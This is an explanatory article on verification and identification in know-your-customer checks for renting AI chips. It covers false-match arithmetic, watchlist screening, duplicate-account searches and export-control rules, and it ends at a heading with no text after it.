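# Verification and identification in customer checks for access to restricted computing power

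## What do "verification" and "identification" mean, and why is access to computing power checked?

Verification and identification are two ways of checking a party that wants access to something. Verification is a one-to-one check in which the party makes a claim about itself and the checker tests it against the evidence, usually a single record that the claim points to. In identification, the checker searches a collection of records for one that belongs to the party, a one-to-many search. Banks, border officers and police forces use both. Sellers of computing power now face demands to do the same, because the most advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips and many developers rent them.

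An invented company, Larkfield Robotics, asks a cloud provider for 4,000 AI chips for three months. On the order form, Larkfield gives its name, its head office and its number in the Irish companies register. The provider verifies Larkfield's identity by having an employee open the register entry with that number and check that the name and address match. The provider can also verify a single property of Larkfield, with or without learning its name, which is called an attribute check. For example, a US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends on where a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Larkfield claims that both headquarters are in Dublin, the provider has one claim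 to test.

Next the employee, or more likely a piece of software, compares Larkfield's name, address and directors with every entry on a government list of sanctioned companies. Every entry has to be checked because Larkfield has not claimed to be any of the companies on the list. This kind of identification is called watchlist screening, and it produces no match, one match, or a few near misses that somebody has to sort out by hand. The provider can also run a duplicate search, which looks through its own files for accounts that share a director, an address or a payment card with Larkfield, since a customer that can't get 40,000 chips under one name might try to get 4,000 under each of ten names.

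Neither check replaces the other. A sanctioned company that applies under its real name will pass verification, because everything it claims is true. Finding no match on the sanctions list does not show that the person who filled in the form has any connection to Larkfield.

### Claims, records and accounts

The National Academies' *Authentication in the Abstract* defines a claim as an assertion that someone has some attribute. The attribute may be an identifier such as a name or serial number, a property such as height, or a third party's statement about the person. For example, a child in line for an amusement park ride with a height requirement in effect claims to be tall enough. The park checks the claim with a sign marking the required height, without learning the child's name.

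To test a claim, the checker compares it with a reference record, such as the entry in the companies register, the photograph in a passport or the fingerprint on file. Enrolment is the step at which a provider creates its own record of a customer. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, defines enrolment as opening an account for an applicant and linking it to what the applicant will later use to log in, such as a password or a security key.

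The first step is identity proofing. Under NIST's guidelines, the checker collects enough details to distinguish the applicant from everyone else the service deals with, confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and then confirms that the applicant is the person the documents describe. Someone using a stolen passport would pass the document check but should fail when the checker compares them with the photograph.

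Authentication happens after enrolment, at every login, when the user shows control of the password, device or key that belongs to the account. It is also a one-to-one check, but a weaker one, because people share passwords and lose tokens. *Biometric Recognition* (National Research Council, 2010) notes that a system can be confident that it has received the right password and still not know who typed it. A successful login also does not correct a bad enrolment. The same report points out that in biometrics, the automated recognition of people by face, fingerprint, voice and similar traits, a closer match between a finger and a stored print does not increase confidence in the name stored with it. If somebody opened the Larkfield account with forged papers, every later login will succeed without alerting the provider to the forgery.

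Identification does not always reveal a name. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, pointed out that a biometric search only distinguishes one subject from the others in a set. The search leads to a civil identity only if someone has stored a name with the record or can link one to it. Similarly, a cloud provider could find that two accounts belong to the same customer without knowing who the customer is.

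The labels "one-to-one" and "one-to-many" are slightly loose. Some biometric software judges a resemblance by also scoring the sample against many other references, so the National Research Council holds that, strictly speaking, no form of recognition compares just one sample with one record. The two checks differ in whether the claim points to a specific record, as it does in verification but not in identification. Similarly, if Larkfield had left out its register number, the employee would have had to search the register by name, and perhaps choose among several Larkfields, before having a single record to verify against.

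### Two vocabularies

These meanings come from biometrics. The international biometric standards define verification as the "process of confirming a biometric claim through biometric comparison", and identification as a search of an enrolment database for one person's record. *Computational Workload in Biometric Identification Systems* reproduces both definitions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Verification vs identification in police biometrics* defines identification more briefly, as the attempt to answer "who is this person?"

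Specialists use these terms inconsistently. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the field's standard glossary, groups verification and identification under "recognition" and advises against using "authentication" as a synonym for either. *Biometric identification*, from the engineers' association IEEE, nevertheless uses "biometric authentication" for the one-to-one check. NIST warns that many of these terms have no single, consistent definition. According to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*, Jim Wayman, the principal UK expert on the ISO vocabulary, told a workshop that a "very large country" failed in its 1990s tender for a national biometric system because the vendors could not tell what it wanted. Wayman thinks that terminology still clashes, and expects a new edition of the standard in 2027.

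Bank rules use the same two words differently. FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, tells banks to identify the customer and verify its identity. To "identify" means to establish who the customer is supposed to be, largely by collecting details, and to "verify" means to test those details against a reliable, independent source. The US regulation, in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, follows the same order. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. Within a reasonable time, it must then verify the customer's identity using documents, such as a passport or articles of incorporation, or other means, such as a comparison with a credit agency's data or a public database. The bank needs a "reasonable belief" that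 it knows who the customer is. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, explains that a bank need not confirm every detail, only enough to support that belief.

Most of what a bank does under its "Customer Identification Program" is verification in the biometric sense, meaning that the customer makes a claim and the bank tests it. The regulation also requires a one-to-many search, in which banks determine whether the customer appears on designated lists of known or suspected terrorists. This requirement has its own paragraph, headed "Comparison with government lists".

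The two vocabularies also clash in checks on access to computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a 2023 US executive order adopted the banks' phrase for its planned checks on foreign cloud customers. But the software that compares an applicant's face with a passport photograph is described in biometric terms. From here on, "verification" means the one-to-one check and "identification" means the one-to-many search, even when a bank or cloud provider does the checking. What banks call identifying a customer is called "collecting details".

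| What the provider does with Larkfield | Term in biometrics | Term in US bank rules | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes down its name, address and register number | Recording a claim | Obtaining identifying information | Collecting details |
| Compares them with the register entry | Verification | Verification | Verification |
| Searches a sanctions list for it | Identification | Comparison with government lists | Identification (watchlist screening) |
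| Searches for its other accounts | Identification | None | Identification (duplicate search) |

The words for errors also change meaning with the setting. At a door that opens for enrolled staff, a false acceptance is a false match, in which the system matches a stranger to an employee's record. In a search for duplicate accounts, a false acceptance is a false non-match, in which the system fails to find the applicant's existing account. A false match in that search wrongly rejects an honest newcomer. The National Research Council therefore mostly avoids "acceptance" and "rejection" and counts false matches and false non-matches, which mean the same thing in both settings.

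### Why governments and companies restrict computing power

Cloud computing means renting computers that stay in the seller's data centre. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent processors, storage or networks and run their own software on them, which can include software for training an AI model from scratch. Someone using a finished chatbot is instead buying software as a service, and cannot run their own software on the hardware. Heim and colleagues explain that developers often rent because a data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips is so expensive to build. The largest sellers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China. Many leading AI companies own a hyperscaler or partner closely with one.

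AI developers need chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are hard to withhold because anyone who has them can copy them, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for controls on this difference. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. The owner of the hardware can deny a user access to it, and anyone with access to the records can measure how much computing a customer has used. Very few firms can design and make the chips, so a government has to intervene in only a few places.

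Export control is currently the reason with the most legal force. The United States restricts shipments of advanced chips to certain countries, but a company in one of those countries can rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the purpose of its November rule was to close that route.

A second reason for these checks is to address misuse. If a provider knows that a customer is building something dangerous or unlawful, it can cut the customer off. If harm has already occurred, investigators can use the provider's records to trace a computing job to a real company. Heim and colleagues compare this with aviation, where airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases.

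Heim and colleagues also see providers as a source of information for governments, which otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies choose to report about themselves. A provider already holds billing data and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use this data to tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing the job has used, without looking at the customer's code.

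These purposes require different information. To apply an export rule about headquarters, a provider only needs to know where the customer is headquartered, which it could in principle establish without learning the customer's name. Tracing a harmful job to whoever ran it is a matter of accountability, which the National Academies observe usually requires someone to identify an individual eventually.

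Proponents of restricting compute acknowledge that the case for it has limits. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised models are dangerous but need little computing power, that better algorithms and hardware reduce the amount developers need, and that customers have an incentive to evade the controls. They also worry about personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and they would exclude small-scale computing from the controls. Heim and colleagues likewise target the few customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. These customers are nearly always companies, and checking them carefully is more affordable than doing the same for every holder of a cloud account.

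### The company, the person and the authority to act

Much of the vocabulary above is meant for human beings. NIST restricts its guidelines to natural persons, and biometric checks can't be applied to a company. Larkfield orders chips through an employee, say its head of engineering, so the provider has to check that Larkfield exists and is what it claims to be, that the employee is who she claims to be, and that Larkfield has authorised her to place the order.

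The company's existence, the person's identity and the person's authority to place the order are separate facts, and any one can be false while the other two hold. Larkfield may be real and its head of engineering may be who she says she is, but she is ordering chips for a private venture that her employer knows nothing about. In another case, the company exists and its head of engineering has the right to sign, but the person on the video call is somebody else. A real person may also hold a valid-looking mandate from a company that was never registered. Authority is easy to overlook, but checking only the company is weak because many company registers are public and anyone can copy a genuine entry onto an order form.

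FATF asks for all three. For the company, it asks for the name, legal form and proof of existence (such as a certificate of incorporation), the powers that bind the company, the names of its senior managers and its registered address. Banks should also verify that anyone who claims to act for a customer has authority to do so, and should identify that person and verify their identity. The US bank regulation is less demanding. Under the eCFR text, a bank looks into the signatories of a company's account only to verify the company, and only when documents and other sources have not established who the company is.

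A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. FATF wants banks to look first for people with a controlling share (for example, more than 25 percent), then for people who exercise control by other means, and, if there are none, to identify the senior managing official. An ultimate parent is a company, and a search for beneficial owners may not establish where that company has its headquarters. Suppose that Larkfield belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a firm with its head office in Shenzhen. Larkfield is still a genuine Irish company, its head of engineering is who she says she is, and her mandate is in order, but the claim that Larkfield and its ultimate parent both have their headquarters in Dublin is false.

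## Why does a one-to-many search make more mistakes than a one-to-one check?

Whenever software compares two different parties, there is a small chance that it will wrongly declare a match. Verification makes one comparison, while identification makes one for every record in the collection, so it has more chances to make this mistake. If Larkfield Robotics has no connection to any of the 20,000 entries on a sanctions list, the screening software must correctly reject all 20,000 to avoid a false match.

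### Scores and thresholds

Comparison software usually produces a similarity score. For faces, it turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how close the two lists are. For companies, it might score how similar two names and addresses are. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it.

Face recognition algorithms do not score matches on a common scale. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's face tests, Patrick Grother (2026) gave several algorithms' scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, and each score was a strong match on its developer's scale. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* adds that a score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

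The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different parties that the software wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a party and its own record that the software wrongly declares no match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so with the same software, the operator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

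For one-to-many searches, NIST counts errors per search. The false alarm rate (formally, the "false positive identification rate") is the share of searches for people who are not in the collection that still return somebody. The miss rate (the "false negative identification rate") is the share of searches for people who are in the collection that fail to return the right record. Lowering the false alarm rate can sharply raise the miss rate. In results that NIST updated in May 2026, an iris recognition algorithm searched records of 500,000 people using one eye per person. With the threshold set for false alarms in 1% of searches, it missed 1.2% of the people it should have found. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 11.3%.

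### From one comparison to many

Let p be the false match rate of a single comparison and N the number of records, and suppose that the applicant is not in the collection. The software correctly rejects any one record with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, it correctly rejects all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

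1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that a cloud provider's software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different companies, so p = 0.0001.

| What the provider compares Larkfield with | N | Expected number of false matches, N × p | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry in the companies register | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Its own files on 1,000 customers | 1,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| A sanctions list with 20,000 entries | 20,000 | 2 | about 86% |

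The software and its threshold are the same in every row. John Daugman's *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* applies the same formula to a less accurate biometric system, which wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 1,000. In a one-to-one check, that system correctly rejects a stranger 99.9% of the time. When it searches 200 records, it produces at least one false match 18% of the time, and with 2,000 records it does so 86% of the time. By about 7,000 records, a false match in a search is more likely than a correct rejection in a one-to-one check.

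If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the chance of a false match in a search of N records is roughly N × p, as long as N × p is well below 1. Daugman concludes that a system searching N records has to be about N times better than a verifier to be equally safe from false matches. He also concludes that a merely good verifier is useless for searching even a medium-sized database.

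The assumption of independence is often wrong. An applicant called Wei Zhang will match many records on a list of names, while one with a rare surname may match none. The average number of false matches is N × p whether or not the comparisons are independent, but this clustering concentrates them on fewer applicants, who get several each. As a result, fewer searches end in a false alarm than the formula predicts.

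Some search software also departs from the formula by design. NIST explains that many developers run N one-to-one comparisons and sort the scores, but others adjust each score based on the rest of the collection, or build an index that lets the software skip most comparisons. Grother reports that with some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the collection grows. However, a score then depends on who else is in the database, and deleting a person from it may no longer be simple. NIST therefore advises testing search systems by running searches, since their one-to-one results may not predict how they will behave.

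In *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2024) rearrange Daugman's formula to find how large a database can safely get, which they call the critical population. In the simplest case, an operator with p = 1 in 10,000 who will tolerate a 1% chance of a false match per search can hold only 100 records. Durbet and colleagues also account for possible error in p, which is estimated from a finite test. If the true rate is twice the measured one, the critical population halves.

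Durbet and colleagues consider an attacker who only needs to match anyone in the database. Suppose that a system lets people in by searching 1,000 stored faces, without asking for a username, and that each comparison has a 1 in a million chance (p) of a false match. Each new face the attacker presents then has about a 0.1% chance of matching someone, so the attacker needs around 700 faces for an even chance of getting in. Against one named account, the attacker would need around 700,000. Durbet and colleagues conclude that current biometric systems are not accurate enough to resist this attack even with small databases. This is a worst case because they assume unlimited attempts, which an operator can restrict.

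The second problem Durbet and colleagues study is whether any two people in the database match each other, a version of the birthday problem. Daugman had earlier derived an approximation by assuming independence. Durbet and colleagues derived an exact version without that assumption, which confirmed his approximation.

A provider faces this problem when it searches all its accounts for duplicates at once, because it then compares every pair of accounts, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. With p = 1 in 10,000, at least one false pair is more likely than not once there are 119 accounts. With 20,000 accounts there are about 200 million pairs, and the provider should expect about 20,000 false ones.

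### What the US face tests show

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests algorithms that developers submit, with separate tracks for one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches. The one-to-one track had more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The track's default threshold allows one false match in a million comparisons. At that threshold, the algorithm in 112th place on photographs taken at borders failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person.

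A false match rate of 1 in a million would be far too high for NIST's largest mugshot search, which covers 12 million people. An algorithm that simply ran 12 million comparisons at that rate would return about 12 false matches per search. To keep false alarms to 1 search in 1,000, it would need a false match rate of about 1 in 12 billion.

The best algorithms come close enough to that standard to be useful. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia's algorithm had a correct match rate of 99.88% in the 12-million mugshot test in early 2023. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest entry ranked first in the same search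 and made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to border photographs. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

Grother placed a 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with personal photographs. Photographs from 2003 to 2021, including one in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score, but a few others failed. As recently as 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found that for at least 5% of images, true and false matches had indistinguishable scores and a human had to decide.

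Daugman's arithmetic still holds, but his warning about merely good verifiers no longer applies to the best recent face algorithms, which can search millions of records with few false matches or missed matches if the photographs are decent. Identical twins remain a problem at any practical threshold. Mistakes in the records are also a problem, since a person enrolled under two names will produce what looks like a false match.

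The error rates behind these averages also differ widely between groups of people. For one 2023 algorithm, NIST found a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 between young Polish men and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. In a search, the gap in the number of false alarms grows with the size of the collection. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and false match rates of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. After 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are on file, the operator should expect about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, even though the database contains fewer women.

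NIST measured the real effect with border photographs of 349,746 people. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women would raise a false alarm. At that setting, one algorithm's false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or around 40%. Part of the gap arose because the database held photographs of 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. But when another algorithm searched the same photographs, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false alarms.

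### When almost nobody is on the list

Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for accounts and 10 of them are on a watchlist. If the search finds 95% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,000 people who are not on the list and 9 or 10 who are.

- Of the 10 listed applicants, the search flags 9 or 10.
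- Of the 99,990 others, it flags about 1,000.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of applicants who are on the list (the base rate), h the share of them that the search finds, and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Here b is 0.0001, and it dominates the result. Improving h from 95% to 100% adds only half a true alarm per 100,000 customers. For half of all alarms to be true, f would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 10,500. With 10,000 entries on the watchlist, the false match rate per comparison would then have to be roughly 1 in 100 million.

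The base rate depends on the use, and is favourable for some searches. NIST points out that when an airline boards passengers by searching for each face among the people booked on the flight, almost everyone is in the collection. A football stadium that screens tens of thousands of visitors a day for a few banned people will find almost none of them in its collection. Shops have the same difficulty as stadiums. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after reporting that its system had generated thousands of false matches.

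### Searching by name

Most watchlist screening compares names, and a name contains much less information than a face. Many people share the same name, spellings vary when names are converted between alphabets, and a search that allows for variant spellings will match more of the wrong people.

Rick Song, the head of Persona, which checks identities for other businesses, wrote in a February 2026 email that more than 99% of hits were false positives, counting both watchlists and lists of "politically exposed persons" (holders of prominent public office and people close to them). The security researcher celeste (2026) published the email in *the watchers, pt. 2* as part of a dispute over Persona's software. Song blamed the small number of attributes compared. The watchlist service that Persona runs for OpenAI, for example, uses only name, birth date and country.

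This is Persona's own figure. Song gave it while defending a product feature meant to clear false hits, and the email doesn't explain how Persona counted. It is still plausible, since the example above also produces 99% false alarms from a search that sounds respectable. The figure alone doesn't support celeste's view that sanctions screening is fundamentally broken. Depending on how rare listed people are, 99% of hits could be false whether the search flags 1 honest applicant in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and Song did not say what share of all applicants get flagged.

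Song also wrote that the 20 worst watchlist entries cause more than 40% of all false positives across Persona's customers. This is a large-scale example of the clustering described earlier. People whose details resemble those entries are often wrongly flagged again at every organisation they sign up with. Financial institutions block the account until somebody resolves the match.

The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how a false hit can harm a person. Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, and the dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, and the report carried an alert that his name matched one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name.

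Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. The Court held that the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and could seek damages. The remaining 6,332 could not, because no business had received their alerts, even though the same software had made the same error about them. For a cloud provider, too, the harm to an honest customer depends heavily on whether someone examines a hit before acting on it.

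### When a search can be reliable

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to search a small collection of photographs. Grother gives the example of a casino that compares visitors with photographs of 500 known cheats, using an algorithm with a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so with 10,000 visitors a day, the staff look into five false alarms daily.

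A duplicate search can also be manageable if it covers only the largest customers. If a provider has 300 customers that rent chips by the thousand, software that wrongly matches 1 pair in 10,000 would flag 3% of honest newcomers. Comparing all 300 customers with each other would produce four or five false matches, which an employee could clear in an afternoon.

Comparing additional attributes helps even more, because the probabilities of a coincidental match on each one multiply together. Suppose that two different people have matching names 1 time in 10,000. If birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, two people share one about 1 time in 20,000. If names and birth dates are also unrelated, both match about 1 time in 200 million. A search of 20,000 records then has a 0.01% chance of a false match, the same as a single comparison by name alone.

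Biometric tests show the same effect. The iris algorithm that missed 11.3% of people when using one eye missed 0.61% when using both, at the same false alarm rate of 0.1%. Idemia's fingerprint algorithm, using two index fingers, missed 0.03% in a search of 1.6 million records at a similar setting, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*.

Names and birth dates are less reliable for identifying people than iris scans and fingerprints. Lists contain mistakes and gaps, so each additional detail that must match makes the search more likely to miss a listed person. If the name and the birth date each match for 95% of listed people, and errors in the two are unrelated, a search that requires both finds only about 90% of them. A listed person can also easily give a false birth date if the provider doesn't verify it against a document. The accuracy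 of the search therefore depends partly on the earlier one-to-one check.

Human review is the usual remedy for the false alarms that remain. NIST distinguishes fully automatic searches from investigations, in which the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them match. If the person being sought isn't in the database, all eight candidates are wrong and the reviewer has to reject every one. Grother warns that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, rushed or untrained, and that leading algorithms do better. People can still outperform the software at telling twins and siblings apart, and at ruling out a match when a small feature appears in only one photograph. Grother's examples of failure include the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks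 in New Jersey after face searches.

A reviewer has to be very accurate to overcome a low base rate. In the earlier example, a reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of the 1,000 false alarms will leave 50 innocent applicants under suspicion, alongside the 9 or 10 who are really on the list. Looking at the same name again won't help much, and a reviewer does better with evidence that the search did not use.

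The feature that Song was defending adds such evidence. Persona's software compares the applicant's face with public photographs of the listed person, but only after the other details have matched, and only if the business has turned the feature on and the applicant consents. In effect, this is a one-to-one check on each candidate the search returns. Even a mediocre face comparison, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, would eliminate all but about one of the 1,000 false alarms.

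The feature can do harm in one way, although Song wrote that it "can never hurt". A false non-match would clear a person who is on the list. Grother describes how people try to cause this by altering their appearance so that the software won't match them to an earlier photograph. A business that lets the face comparison dismiss hits automatically accepts some of that risk in exchange for far fewer delays to honest applicants.

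If Larkfield's name resembles one on the sanctions list, the provider can't use a photograph to tell the two companies apart. It has to compare other details that the list may record, such as a registration number, an address or the names of the directors.

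## Which of the two checks does each access rule need?

A one-to-many search makes more mistakes than a one-to-one check, so a provider has good reason to search only when an access rule requires it. That depends mostly on what the customer has to show. A customer who logs in has to show that it is the account holder, which takes a one-to-one check. Sanctions screening requires a search, because the customer has to show that it isn't any of the companies on the list.

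### Positive and negative recognition

Biometrics researchers distinguish "positive recognition", which checks whether you are who you claim to be, from "negative recognition", which checks whether you are someone you deny being. According to *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, Ross and Prabhakar, 2004), positive recognition prevents several people from using the same identity, as colleagues do when they share a badge, while negative recognition prevents one person from using several identities. The denial is often implicit. For example, a driver who applies for a second licence under a new name is in effect denying that they hold the first.

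*Using Biometric Identification Technologies in the Election Process* (Wayman, 2001), a report for the US Federal Election Commission, distinguishes positive from negative recognition. Positive recognition compares a person with one record and can be voluntary, because anyone who dislikes the fingerprint reader can show their papers to a clerk instead. Negative recognition compares the person with every record and has to be mandatory, because otherwise a fraudster could enrol repeatedly by declining to give fingerprints.

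A one-to-one check can't by itself establish a negative claim such as "I have no other account here." If a provider has N accounts on file, the claim means that none of the N accounts belongs to the customer, but a one-to-one check tests only one of them. In verification, the customer chooses which one, and a customer with a hidden account won't choose that account. The National Research Council similarly notes that people on watchlists have little motive to present a password or token that would get them turned away.

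An exception is when proving a positive claim also proves the negative one. A company has only one head office, so if Larkfield proves that its head office is in Dublin, it has also proved that the office isn't in Shenzhen. This doesn't work for accounts, because a customer with one account may have nine others.

Jain and colleagues hold that passwords, keys and cards may be enough for positive recognition but that only biometrics can establish a negative claim. This makes sense for people, because they can leave a card at home but always carry their fingerprints. A company has no biometrics, and although its register number is hard to change, its owner can register another company and get a new number. Negative claims by companies therefore depend on records of who owns and runs them, which are easier to falsify than fingerprints.

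### Six questions for a provider

**Is this the account holder who enrolled?** Verification is enough, as long as the provider linked a key, device or password to the account at enrolment. If the provider wrongly accepts a login, a thief can use Larkfield's chips at Larkfield's expense. If it wrongly rejects one, an engineer loses access until somebody restores it.

A provider shouldn't treat one failed login as proof of an attack, because base rates matter in verification too. The National Research Council imagines a dormitory door that wrongly rejects 0.1% of residents and wrongly admits 0.1% of impostors. If one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, about half of all rejections will be of residents, and if no impostors try the door, every rejection will be a mistake.

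**Is this a real company, and may this person act for it?** Verification is enough, but the provider has to check the company, the employee and her authority separately. The evidence of authority, such as a board resolution, is usually the hardest to test, because the company holds it. The provider can telephone the company, but has to find the number independently, since a fraudster will have put their own on the order form. If the provider makes a mistake here, a stranger could get chips in Larkfield's name.

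**Does the customer belong to a permitted class?** An attribute check is enough if there is reliable evidence of the attribute. For a rule about headquarters, the evidence has to cover the whole chain of ownership. Larkfield can prove that a Singapore holding company owns it, but the provider also has to check the negative claim that no parent company owns the holding company. The provider can do this without a search if it can get a complete list of shareholders. If the listed people own 100% of the shares, no parent company can own any, although somebody may still control the holding company in another way, such as by contract.

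**Is the customer absent from a list of barred parties?** The provider has to search the list, and both the list and the customer's file need enough detail to tell similar names apart. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a rule of this kind that would prevent companies on the Entity List, a US government list of parties subject to special export restrictions, from renting computing power above a set amount. Errors in the search can give a barred company access or cause an honest one to be delayed or turned away.

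Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but a government can't recall chips that have been exported. If a check misses a customer it should have caught, the mistake therefore does less harm when the provider discovers it early. Cutting off access helps less once the customer has trained and downloaded a model.

**Is this the same party as another account?** To answer this, the provider has to search for duplicates across every account the rule covers, using details it has collected in the same form from each customer. If the search misses a match, a banned customer can return or a large one can exceed its limit. If it wrongly matches two strangers, either could lose access because of what the other did.

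**Who was behind a known misuse?** If investigators know which account ran the job, they can look up its holder. The answer is only as reliable as the identity proofing at enrolment. If they have only a trace, such as an internet address or a file from the job, they have to search the activity logs. *Biometrics Frequently Asked Questions*, a US government guide, calls a search "closed-set" when the person is known to be in the database and "open-set" when they may not be. Tracing a job is closed-set if investigators know which provider's hardware ran it and that provider's logs are complete. Otherwise the search is open-set, and the best match may be an innocent customer.

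How much each kind of error matters also depends on the purpose of the check. Jain and colleagues observe that police searching for a criminal will examine many wrong candidates by hand to avoid missing the right one, while the operator of a highly secure site cares most about keeping impostors out. A provider tracing misuse can set a low threshold if a person reviews every candidate before anyone acts. The same threshold would be harmful in a system that blocks accounts automatically.

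| Question | Check needed | Records that must exist | Cost of missing a bad customer | Cost of a mistake about an honest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the account holder? | Verification (authentication) | A key, device or password linked to the account | A thief uses the account | The user is locked out |
| Is the company real, and may this person act for it? | Verification of company, person and authority | Register entry, identity document, proof of authority | A stranger orders in the company's name | A delayed or lost order |
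| Is it in a permitted class? | Verification (attribute check) | Evidence of the attribute, such as headquarters and ownership | A company outside the class gets access | An eligible company is refused |
| Is it absent from a barred list? | Identification (watchlist screening) | A detailed list and verified customer details | A barred party gets access | A delay, a refusal or a damaged reputation |
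| Is it the same party as another account? | Identification (duplicate search) | Comparable details for every account | Limits and bans fail | Two strangers are treated as one |
| Who was behind a misuse? | A direct look-up if the account is known, otherwise identification | Activity logs and the identity established at enrolment | The culprit remains unknown | An innocent customer gets the blame |

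### One customer with four accounts

Suppose a rule limits each customer to 1,000 chips at a time, and a businesswoman wants 1,200. She registers four companies and opens an account for each, two at provider A and two at provider B. She orders 300 chips through each account. The companies all exist, her passport is genuine and she has authority to act for all four, so every account passes verification and she gets 1,200 chips.

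| Accounts linked | Largest total found | Is the breach visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | No |
| The two at A, and separately the two at B | 600 | No |
| All four | 1,200 | Yes |

Even a perfect duplicate search by each provider would not reveal the breach, because each would find only 600 chips, which is below 1,000. If she had opened all four accounts at A, A could have caught her, but only under several conditions.

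The rule must first define "customer". If each company counts as a customer, she has broken no rule. If the limit applies to the companies' ultimate owner, A must record the beneficial owners of every account, however small. A provider that asks about owners only when an order exceeds 500 chips will never include her accounts in the search. This is Wayman's point about mandatory enrolment, applied to companies. A must also verify the ownership details, since she could list a friend as the owner of two of the companies, and repeat the search when ownership changes, since she could buy a company that already has an account.

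To link accounts across providers, A and B would need to record owners in the same way and combine their records. They would also need to keep a total of the chips each owner is renting and update it whenever an order begins or ends. They could exchange customer lists, or both could report to a central body that matches the owners and adds up their chips.

Egan and Heim recognised this problem in their 2023 proposal. Their threshold is a total number of computing operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. They say providers would have to collaborate with each other and with the government to make evasion harder. They also want the US government to publish guidance on how providers can share information under antitrust law, since they are competitors.

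A threshold based on operations also prevents customers from getting around a limit on chips held at one time by renting fewer chips for longer. Renting 1,000 chips for a year provides as many chip-hours as renting 12,000 for a month. However, providers would have to keep and combine records of past use and current orders.

Combining records also produces more false matches, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of customers. Suppose ten providers each have 300 large customers, and their software wrongly matches 1 pair in 10,000. If each provider searches only its own customers, they should expect about 45 false pairs in total. If they pool all 3,000 customers, they should expect about 450. Staff could still review that many, but they would need information from two competing companies to resolve most of them.

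### Moving the search to enrolment

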